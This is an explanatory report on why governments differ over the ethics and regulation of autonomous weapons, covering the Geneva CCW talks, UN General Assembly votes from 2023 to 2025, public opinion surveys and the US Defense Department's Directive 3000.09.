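# Why Governments Differ on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons, and What That Means for International Limits

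## What autonomous weapons are and what governments disagree about

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots", in Geneva for more than a decade under a United Nations treaty on conventional arms. Most governments say they want binding international rules. A few militarily important ones, including Russia and the United States, say existing law is enough. Their position may reflect indifference to the ethics of letting a machine choose whom it kills, but other motives could also explain it.

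### A weapon that finds its own target

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) builds the Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target to crash into. The Harpy's targets are air-defence radars. In its brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), IAI calls the aircraft "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget", and says a crew can launch it with no prior intelligence on where the radar is. When the Harpy's seeker detects the right kind of radar signal, the aircraft dives on the source. The crew chooses the type of target and the search area, but nobody approves the particular strike, and which radar the Harpy attacks depends on which ones are transmitting.

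Autonomous weapons do not require artificial intelligence. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral humanitarian organisation behind the Geneva Conventions, explains that sensors detect heat, shape, movement or radio signals, and the weapon strikes when these match a generalised "target profile". By that test, landmines are crude autonomous weapons, and so are the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The ICRC finds that militaries typically use today's systems against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a human supervisor who can step in. It also sees these practices loosening. It is hard to know how far, because in August 2026 the UNOG Newsroom's *Autonomous weapon controls* still described reports of fully autonomous drones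 on the battlefield as unconfirmed.

A remotely piloted drone may look much like an autonomous weapon in the air, but a human pulls the trigger, as CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* notes. The difference can be small. IAI also makes the Mini Harpy, which locks on to radar emissions too, and Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* quotes the company as promising operators control "up to the last moment", including the power to call off the attack. Whether such a weapon counts as autonomous depends on whether it would strike if the operator did nothing. That depends on software and orders, neither of which an observer on the ground can see.

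An AI decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. It is not itself an autonomous weapon, because a person still decides on each target. That person may have very little time and may rarely disagree with the software. This is a serious concern, but it falls outside the category that governments have been negotiating over.

Governments also define the category to suit themselves. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, take the US Defense Department's definition as the standard one. It covers any weapon that can select and engage targets after activation without further operator input, even if an operator is watching and could override it. Britain until recently used a far more demanding test, under which an autonomous system had to be capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction".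 Hardly any machine would have met that test, so Britain could declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans for any. China also has a narrow definition. A government's promise to forgo "autonomous weapons" therefore restricts only the weapons that fit the definition it uses.

### The ethical objections

The objection from dignity is that a machine should not decide who dies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric relied on it in a joint appeal of August 2026, calling the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line". The objection rests on the idea that the decision to kill should be made by a person who knows that the target is a human being. A sensor that matches a heat signature to a profile has no such knowledge. The objection applies equally when the machine makes no mistake and hits an enemy soldier whom a rifleman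 could lawfully have shot.

That is a strength of the argument, but it is also the point critics attack. An artillery shell does not recognise its victims either, and few people think shelling an enemy trench violates the victims' dignity in addition to killing them. A defender can answer that the gunner at least had a belief about who was in the trench when he fired, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon may have no particular victim in mind. Reasonable people, and presumably reasonable governments, disagree about whether that difference is important enough to support the argument.

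A separate objection is that no one could fairly be blamed if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The best-known version is in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper, *Killer Robots*. The programmers may have warned of the weapon's limits and could not foresee everything it would do, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Later writers call this absence of anyone to hold responsible the responsibility gap. Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so an army that cannot meet that condition should not use the weapon.

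The obvious reply is that the person who activated the weapon is responsible for what it does. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, argues that existing weapons are tools with no moral agency, so the operator who chose to use one is a better candidate for blame. The ICRC, though critical of these weapons, also insists that humans always make the decision to attack and remain accountable for it. This seems right for a Harpy. The reply gets weaker as the weapon's behaviour gets harder to foresee, because it is unfair to convict a commander of a result she had no way to expect. The size of the responsibility gap therefore depends largely on how predictable the weapon is.

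Unpredictability is also a separate objection, both ethical and legal. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military targets. It forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and it requires precautions, including calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. It also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Someone has to make these judgments about an actual situation, and the user of an autonomous weapon has to make them in advance, for every strike the weapon might carry out wherever and whenever it is active.

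A commander can sometimes judge before activating a weapon whether its target will still be lawful when it strikes. A warship, for example, will still be a military target in an hour. But a bus that carried troops this morning may carry schoolchildren by the afternoon, and a soldier may drop his rifle and raise his hands between activation and strike. Machine learning makes prediction harder if the system can change its own behaviour after launch, and swarms can behave in ways that are predictable only as probabilities. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand or predict to "blind firing", and concludes that existing law already forbids it.

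### The case in favour, and the reply

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued the other side in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He argued that soldiers kill people they should not kill out of fear, exhaustion, anger or a desire for revenge, none of which affects a robot. A robot does not need to shoot first to save itself, so it can wait until it is sure, and it could keep a record of what happened. *Warfare* quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who described the military appeal more bluntly in 2005: "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." The same entry cites research in which up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Sending a machine forward also keeps a soldier out of danger, which is a moral as well as a military consideration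 for any government with an army.

This is a real ethical argument, but it is about what machines could achieve, and it holds only if they can tell a fighter from a civilian, or from a fighter who has given up. A generalised target profile is least reliable in the situations where frightened soldiers do their worst, such as a checkpoint, a house search or a confused surrender. An enemy can also hack or deceive a machine. A flaw in a target profile is present in every copy of the weapon, whereas a soldier's panic is one person's failure. Sparing one's own troops also carries a risk, because a war is easier to start when a government expects few casualties, and Guterres and Spoljaric warn against weapons that "make it easier to wage war". Finally, a lower error rate does not answer the objection from dignity, which would apply even if the weapon made no errors.

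Together, these arguments support autonomous weapons most clearly for shooting down missiles and least clearly for shooting at people. The ICRC makes roughly the same distinction. Since 2021 it has asked states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. It has also asked them to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Maurer, as ICRC president, justified the second prohibition by citing the protection of civilians and wounded soldiers and "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity".

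Everything else would stay legal under restrictions. The ICRC would allow such weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. It would limit how long, how widely and how often they can strike, and it wants a human able to supervise and switch them off where feasible, with a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism where not. The Harpy, the textbook autonomous weapon, could therefore survive the ICRC's treaty, though under tight limits. (Radars do have crews, which is awkward for anyone whose main concern is dignity.)

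### Where governments negotiate

States have been trying to agree on rules for autonomous weapons within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would most naturally be another protocol. The parties decide by consensus, which keeps the major military powers in the talks but lets any party block a proposal.

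Since 2017 the work has fallen to a Group of Governmental Experts, which despite its name is a meeting of state delegations. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words allowed the group to work on the content without settling the main disagreement, which is whether the instrument should be legally binding. A binding instrument is a treaty or protocol, and a state that joins one breaks the law if it ignores its duties under it. A political declaration records what governments intend to do, so a government that later changes its mind may be embarrassed but has broken no law.

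States spent much of that time debating which weapons to cover. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on the word "lethal" in "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), the usual UN term. Most other states wanted to remove the word because it might create a loophole for weapons that only injure people or damage objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to include only systems that identify targets as well as select and engage them, partly to exclude guided missiles. Bruun and colleagues attribute these seemingly technical disputes to states' vested interests in keeping certain weapons outside a future instrument.

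Those who wanted a wider definition won some of the points. The December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), made clear that a weapon is not excluded just because a human sets its target parameters in advance or because it can be used without killing. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, stated for the record at the last session in September 2026 that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Lundgren and Wood consider the final wording too broad because even a system that engages only objects could qualify, since falling debris can kill people.

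There is growing support for a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, but versions of it differ in what they would prohibit. The version that Bruun and colleagues describe would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Those weapons are already illegal, so a government could accept the prohibition without giving anything up. The ICRC also wants to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, which would be new law. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written just before the final session, it objected that the draft had no such ban. It proposed one for weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines.

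Governments also disagree about what existing law requires of people. Most endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" during the 2025 talks, but they can mean different things by it. According to Bruun and colleagues, Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that humanitarian law implicitly requires such control, while the United States considers it useful guidance for complying with the law but denies that it is a legal requirement.

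The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) credits the report with affirming that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. The group also blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the report, whose final version dropped references to predictability, explainability and ethical considerations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, had counted 66 CCW parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. That was just over half of the membership, but opening negotiations requires consensus. The report left the next step to the CCW's review conference in November 2026. The chair told a preparatory meeting that the conference would also decide by consensus, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review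 Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### Four meanings of "less concerned"

A government that blocks a treaty most others want may be accused of caring less about the ethics. That charge can mean four different things, each with different consequences for what limits are possible.

A government may reject the moral objection because it sees nothing particularly wrong with a machine selecting a human target, or because it believes, as Arkin does, that machines will spare more people than they wrongly kill. Appeals to dignity will not persuade such a government, but it might still accept limits for other reasons, such as fear of accidents.

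A government may also accept the objection but think that existing law already deals with it. Türkiye is a fairly clear example of the legal half of this view. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told the September session that references to human control set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law, and that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. A government that sincerely holds this position should be able to name the rules it has in mind and show that its own forces follow them, for instance through the legal reviews that many states carry out on new weapons.

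Third, the government may share the objection but expect its rivals to cheat. The ICRC observes that military powers have been reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries do, and it sees the same reluctance behind the lack of progress in nuclear disarmament. If this is the motive, the government's position should shift when the threat changes or when someone offers a credible way to verify compliance.

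Lastly, a government may have done its moral reasoning and kept it secret. Militaries have ordinary reasons for secrecy, since a full account of when a weapon will and will not fire would help an enemy defeat it. Türkiye added in the same statement that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. That position is about technology, and outsiders cannot tell from it, or from silence about ethics, how carefully a government has weighed the ethics.

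A government can hold more than one of these positions at a time. Whatever it believes, its diplomats have good reason to voice the second, that existing law is sufficient, because this commits the state to nothing new. It is also easier to say in Geneva than that their government does not object to these weapons, does not trust other states, or would rather not discuss the subject. Statements alone therefore cannot show which positions a government holds. What it does with its own weapons is better evidence, when outsiders can see it.

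## How governments vote and what cross-country studies find

UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons create no legal duties, and a government can support one without changing anything its army does. But the votes are public, cover nearly every country, and have taken place every year since 2023. They are the best available record of which governments disagree with the majority and which have changed position.

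### The votes since 2023

Austria has sponsored the resolutions with a changing group of other states. All member states can vote on each text twice, first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and again some weeks later in the plenary. The table gives the plenary votes. Its totals for the first two years come from the official records, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Human Rights Watch (2024) lists the states that opposed or abstained in 2023, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists those that did so in 2025.

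| Plenary vote | In favour | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4: Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | 11: China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 26 |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3: Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 15: China, India, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, Ukraine, Poland, Romania, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Fiji, Nicaragua | 9 |
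| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 7: Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye | 16 |

In October 2026 the First Committee approved another resolution with 163 states in favour, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The coalition reported 156 in favour at the same stage a year earlier (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). We cannot tell from the new total whether any opponent changed sides.

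Higher attendance accounted for most of the growth between the 2023 and 2024 votes, after which Human Rights Watch (2024) spoke of "wide and growing state support". The 2023 plenary voted three days before Christmas and 26 states did not take part, compared with nine in 2024. Support as a share of votes cast was 91% in 2023, 90% in 2024 and 93% in 2025, when the United States voted against.

### What a yes or a no commits a government to

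The Assembly has asked for little in its resolutions. In 2023 it requested a report from the Secretary-General, and in 2024 it arranged two days of informal talks in New York, which 96 states attended the following May. It did less in 2025, when it called on the CCW's parties to finish the experts' draft "with a view to future negotiations" and encouraged states to keep talking but, as Bruun and colleagues point out, scheduled nothing.

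A government can therefore vote yes and still not want a treaty. In 2024, the United States voted for the resolution, which contained no mandate for treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch reports that the mandate was missing because a small number of states, notably the United States, "vigorously opposed" one.

Fewer countries give their support as the commitment gets more specific. By Human Rights Watch's count, more than 100 countries considered a new treaty necessary by the end of 2023. In September 2025 Brazil spoke in Geneva for 42 CCW parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, and even they left open whether the result should be legally binding. By September 2026 the number ready to negotiate on that basis had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Part of the gap between 70 and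 164 exists because a third of UN members do not belong to the CCW. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada voted with Austria for the 2024 resolution in New York, but they were much more cautious in Geneva in September 2025 and were not among the 42 countries Brazil spoke for.

A no vote is ambiguous too. According to the UN General Assembly's record, Russia's delegate said in 2023 that his government opposed the draft because it was aimed at undermining the expert group in Geneva. This is an objection to the forum, and it does not amount to saying that machines should be free to choose human targets. It is also a convenient objection for Russia, which has a veto in the Geneva group but not in the General Assembly.

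A vote on nuclear weapons in December 2025 shows this more clearly. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control over the weapons' command systems, including any that use AI. Nine states voted against, among them Britain, France and the United States, although all three had already promised, in a joint paper for the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The draft also described human control as a requirement "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and nuclear powers tend to dislike texts that take their disarmament for granted. A vote against the text therefore did not mean that a government was willing to let a computer launch a nuclear war, and the votes on autonomous weapons deserve the same caution.

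### Who moved

Eight states have never supported one of these resolutions in a plenary vote. Russia and Belarus opposed all three. China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained each time. North Korea went from abstaining to opposing in 2024, and Israel did so in 2025.

The most important change was the United States' switch from yes in 2024 to no in 2025. Bruun and colleagues think that the new US administration, rising geopolitical tension and objections to the particular wording probably help to explain both this switch and Israel's. The ethical questions had not changed in the twelve months between the votes.

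India moved the other way, from opposing the resolution in 2023 to abstaining in 2024. In 2025 it neither opposed it nor abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. It is hard to tell from these votes whether India's view of the weapons softened. In December 2024, Human Rights Watch still listed it among the powers that had repeatedly blocked proposals for treaty negotiations in Geneva.

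Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine joined the abstainers in 2024. Ukraine was fighting a Russian invasion, and the other five are NATO members on or near the alliance's eastern edge. Fear of a Russian attack is probably part of the reason, since governments that feel threatened do not want to give up a weapon they may need. But Finland, which has a longer border with Russia than any of these five, voted in favour, and a year later only Poland was still abstaining, although the threat from Russia had hardly eased. Fear alone should have produced steadier votes, so the governments may also have objected to something in the 2024 text that the 2025 text left out. They may have objected to the New York talks, which could have drawn the subject away from Geneva and its consensus rule.

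In May 2023 Argentina was one of 14 governments that submitted to the CCW a draft protocol on autonomous weapons that would have been legally binding. It voted for the 2024 resolution but abstained in 2025, even though that text was nonbinding. Argentina's government seems to have been moving closer to the United States on a range of subjects, including autonomous weapons. For example, both countries abstained in 2024 on the yearly resolution for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, as the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* records. In 2025 both switched to voting no, and Israel was the only other opponent.

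Smaller states' votes can be even harder to interpret. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that Niger opposed the 2023 draft in committee. Niger abstained in the plenary seven weeks later and voted in favour the following year. Burundi supported the 2024 resolution and opposed the 2025 one. Neither country is a leading developer of military AI. Their votes may reflect instructions from the capital, a favour to a larger partner or a diplomat's own decision, so inferring a moral position from any of them would be unwise.

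No simple trait seems to explain which governments hold out. Human Rights Watch notes that many of the 2024 opponents and abstainers have invested heavily in military AI, but so have France, Britain and South Korea, which voted in favour. Most of the eight consistent hold-outs are authoritarian, but Israel is not, and plenty of authoritarian governments vote yes. Fear of attack explains Israel's votes better than those of Saudi Arabia's neighbours, most of which voted in favour in 2024. These traits also overlap, and with only eight consistent hold-outs, no statistical method could separate their effects with much confidence. It is harder still because governments vote yes for different reasons, and a model would count Austria and the United States in 2024 as holding the same position.

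### Three per cent of votes, 44% of spending

Six of the 177 states that voted in December 2025, or 3.4%, opposed the resolution. Those six account for a much larger share of military spending.

The standard estimates come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). For 2024, the last full year before the vote, SIPRI put world military spending at $2,718 billion. The United States spent $997 billion of that, Russia about $149 billion and Israel about $47 billion. Belarus and Burundi spend too little to affect the result, and SIPRI has no figure for North Korea. The three large spenders together come to $1,193 billion:

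1,193 ÷ 2,718 = 44% of world military spending.

China abstained, so it does not belong among the opponents, but a treaty without China would leave out the world's second-largest military budget. Adding China's estimated $314 billion to the opponents' military spending brings the total to $1,507 billion, or 55%. The group's share of voting states rises only from 3.4% to 4.0%.

The opponents' share of spending depends heavily on the United States. Russia, Belarus and North Korea, the opponents in 2024, account for a little under 6% on the same 2024 spending figures. The share rises to 44% for the following year's opponents, almost entirely because they include the United States, whose position changed after an election and could change again after another.

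Military spending is also a rough measure of which countries matter for autonomous weapons. Budgets pay for salaries, pensions, submarines and barracks, most of which have nothing to do with autonomy. SIPRI converts budgets into dollars at market exchange rates, which makes Chinese and Russian forces look smaller than they are, because soldiers and equipment cost less there. Some of the relevant weapons are also cheap, so a country with a modest budget and a good drone industry may be closer to fielding autonomous weapons at scale than a richer one that buys frigates.

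Both counts are still useful. The number of states matters because the General Assembly decides by majority. Bruun and colleagues note that supporters could move treaty negotiations there, or outside the UN, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A large majority also makes it more embarrassing to be in the minority. The spending share better indicates how much of the world's military activity such a treaty would leave untouched if the hold-outs refused to join.

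Neither count decides the outcome in Geneva, because under the consensus rule a single objection can block an agreement. Russian opposition weakened the final agreement at the CCW conference in November 2026, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### A text that bound nobody

If governments resisted only binding law, they should be willing to sign principles that create no legal duties. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain are a test of this. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, and South Korea and Spain hosted the later ones. The summits cover all military uses of AI, including logistics, intelligence and decision support, not just autonomous weapons.

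Each summit ended with a document that governments could endorse. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn describe these documents as mostly common-sense commitments, such as using AI in ways that comply with humanitarian law.

| Summit | Document | Endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | about 60 |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | about 60 |
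| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 |

The United States endorsed the 2023 and 2024 documents. China endorsed the 2023 document but declined the 2024 one. Neither endorsed the 2026 document, and both sent much smaller delegations to Spain than to Seoul. Of the 85 participating countries, 35 endorsed the 2026 document, according to BTW Media's *US and China Opt Out of Military AI Principles at Global Summit*, which lists human control over AI systems, clear chains of command and risk assessment among the principles.

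So resistance extends beyond binding law, though the reason is less clear. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", according to BTW Media. In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties would be better off if both showed restraint, but each does better by not showing it, whatever the other does, so neither holds back. A government in that position might sincerely favour responsible AI and still refuse to be the first to show restraint.

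That explanation works well for a treaty but less well for this document. A country can break a non-binding promise to assess risks the day after signing it, so signing gives a rival very little to exploit. A more plausible reason to refuse even an innocuous text is the fear that it could become the starting point for a stricter one. The United States gave a similar reason when it opposed a separate UN resolution on military AI in November 2025. Its delegation warned that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime", as quoted in Klare (2025), *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

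Endorsements fell from about 60 to 35, and Horowitz and Kahn attribute much of the drop to uncertainty about relations with Washington. A government unsure how its relationship with the United States will develop may hesitate to sign a statement of principle that the United States might oppose. The drop should not be taken as 25 governments losing interest in the ethics. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, the American refusal lowered the total by more than one endorsement, because it also discouraged others from signing.

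In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI that set up informal talks in Geneva, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed it. China neither opposed it nor abstained. But China did abstain in the vote on autonomous weapons the same day and declined the summit text two months later, so its objections evidently depend on the forum and the wording.

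### What people in nine countries think

Campaigners claim to speak for the public, and governments sometimes do too. If people in countries that resist limits on autonomous weapons cared less about machines killing people, that could explain their governments' position.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. For this study, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data, which makes it harder to present a chance result as a prediction.

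Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Three were non-lethal uses, in which the AI found enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommended evacuation routes or controlled drones that disrupted enemy communications. In two others, the AI was a decision-support system that identified targets for future air strikes or suggested attack options during combat. Only the last use was an autonomous weapon, a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

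People were more comfortable with non-lethal uses than with lethal ones, and less comfortable the more the machine did by itself. In all nine countries, including China and the United States, they were least comfortable with the autonomous weapon. The researchers describe public opinion as "conditionally permissive", meaning that people accept a good deal of military AI but are most uneasy about this use.

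They also measured principled objections by asking respondents how strongly they agreed with three statements: that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. People who agreed more strongly rated the autonomous weapon lower, but agreement only weakly predicted how people rated the six uses taken together. The strongest predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views about military force. People who saw more risks in AI were somewhat more supportive of its military use. The researchers suggest that some people may see a dangerous technology as one their country needs.

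Differences between countries were moderate. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia tended to support military AI more, as did people in Britain and the United States who trusted the United States. The researchers found that people in different countries used the six-item scale somewhat differently, so national averages on the full scale are not comparable. They instead compared countries on the lethal and non-lethal uses separately. This problem does not affect the finding that the autonomous weapon ranked last in every country.

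The measures also have limits. A "defence system" that destroys "enemy units" sounds like something that protects a base from tanks, and respondents might have reacted more strongly to a drone hunting individual soldiers through a town. Agreement with the three statements of principle can also reflect practical concerns. Someone who expects the machines to kill civilians by mistake could easily agree that they are "morally unacceptable" and be counted as a principled opponent, although better technology might change her mind.

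### Opposition that depends on the question

In 2018, Ipsos polled people in 26 countries for the campaign against autonomous weapons, and 61% opposed using the weapons in war. A similar poll in 28 countries two years later found 62% opposed. In 2018, about six in ten respondents in both China and Russia were opposed, as were slightly more than half of Americans. These results look more striking than those of the 2026 survey, but they are not directly comparable, because people in the 2026 survey rated several uses on a scale instead of supporting or opposing one. Still, the older polls and the 2026 survey both found unease about letting machines make lethal decisions, including in countries whose governments resist new rules.

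The strength of that unease depends on what else people hear. In two experiments published in 2016 as *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz described different circumstances to different groups of Americans. Support for developing the weapons rose when respondents were told that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and respondents were much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops. A poll that mentions neither circumstance measures reactions to the weapons in isolation, which is not how a government at war would present them.

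More recent work by Horowitz and Maxey, summarised by Jungherr and colleagues, divides opponents of autonomous weapons into two groups. Some hold a moral conviction that humans should make life-and-death decisions. Others object because of what they expect the weapons to do, and would object less if they were effective. Evidence that the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers do could persuade the second group but not the first. The size of each group would matter greatly to any government that expected to have to defend these weapons in public.

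### Why public opinion explains so little

The survey results are too similar across countries to explain why their governments differ. People in all nine places liked the autonomous weapon least of the six uses. Yet in 2024 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States voted for the UN resolution, while China abstained and Taiwan has no vote. A year later the United States opposed the resolution. The strength of feeling might differ enough between countries to matter, but the moderate differences that Jungherr and colleagues found do not suggest it.

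The timing also supports this conclusion. The United States changed its vote within a year, and a change in leadership is a simpler explanation than a large swing in public opinion on a subject most Americans rarely think about.

The survey also left out most of the countries whose governments it would be most useful to know about, including Russia, Israel, India, Türkiye, Ukraine and North Korea, where polling would hardly have been possible. In Russia, Belarus, Iran and Saudi Arabia, voters cannot remove the leadership over its weapons policy, and people who dislike that policy may be reluctant to tell a pollster. Among the countries surveyed, this problem clearly arises only in China. Chinese respondents, like those in every other country surveyed, ranked the autonomous weapon last, but that result does little to explain why Beijing abstains.

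Voters in democracies could in principle impose a limit, but enough of them would have to know what their army was using and care about it when they voted. Secrecy makes it hard for them to know. Jungherr and colleagues did not study how opinion affects policy, but they mention a possible "permissive consensus", in which the public leaves a government free to act because it does not strongly object to most of what the government does. The United States and Israel would be the places to look for voters imposing a limit, since both have elections and both opposed the 2025 resolution.

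## The United States: published internal rules and opposition to a treaty

Of the six governments that voted against the 2025 resolution, the United States almost certainly publishes the most about how it approves autonomous weapons. The main document is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a standing order to the Department of Defense's own staff and forces. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks signed the current revision in January 2023, when she held the same post. The directive is policy, not law, so the department can change it without asking Congress.

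### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) emphasizes this because several news reports have claimed that it does.

The rules first classify a weapon by how specifically an operator has chosen its targets. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only an individual target, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model. So a missile that steers itself to one chosen formation is semi-autonomous, whereas the Harpy, which searches for any radar of the right type, would count as autonomous.

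An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials unless its intended use falls under an exemption. The directive exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle or ship against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects such as incoming missiles;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again by firing only at objects;
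- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects.

None of these exemptions applies to autonomous weapons that select people as targets, so any such weapon that the directive covers needs senior approval or a waiver. The ICRC wants to prohibit these weapons. Both the Pentagon and the ICRC treat them as a special case, but they disagree on whether an official should ever be able to approve them.

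The directive does not cover mines (which the ICRC counts as crude autonomous weapons), cyber capabilities, or any system that is not itself a weapon. That last exclusion probably leaves out a lot of decision-support software.

### What the reviewers check

The three officials review a weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding, which means making it available for operational use.

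| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The system, its training and its doctrine have demonstrably allowed it |
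| Failures | The design makes failures less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for new causes of failure |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including against enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

At the first stage, the officials also check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends and, if it cannot, will break off or ask for new instructions. They check that the design accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target.

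These are sensible questions, and a weapon that honestly passed all of them would be much safer than one that was never reviewed. But the directive gives no numbers. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the officials decide what is acceptable.

The military's stated plan for using a weapon can determine whether it needs senior review. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, but the forces field them as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. A commander who wants to use such a weapon autonomously needs specific approval, unless the use falls under an exemption. Outsiders would not be able to see whether the commander had that approval.

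Any of the four officials who take part in one or both stages of the senior review can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it, citing urgent military need. A waiver removes the two rounds of approval and the list of things to verify, but the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review still apply, as they do to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

### A public procedure and undisclosed decisions

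The Department of Defense's announcement of the 2023 revision, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, described the department as a "transparent global leader". That description is fair for the department's procedure but not for its decisions.

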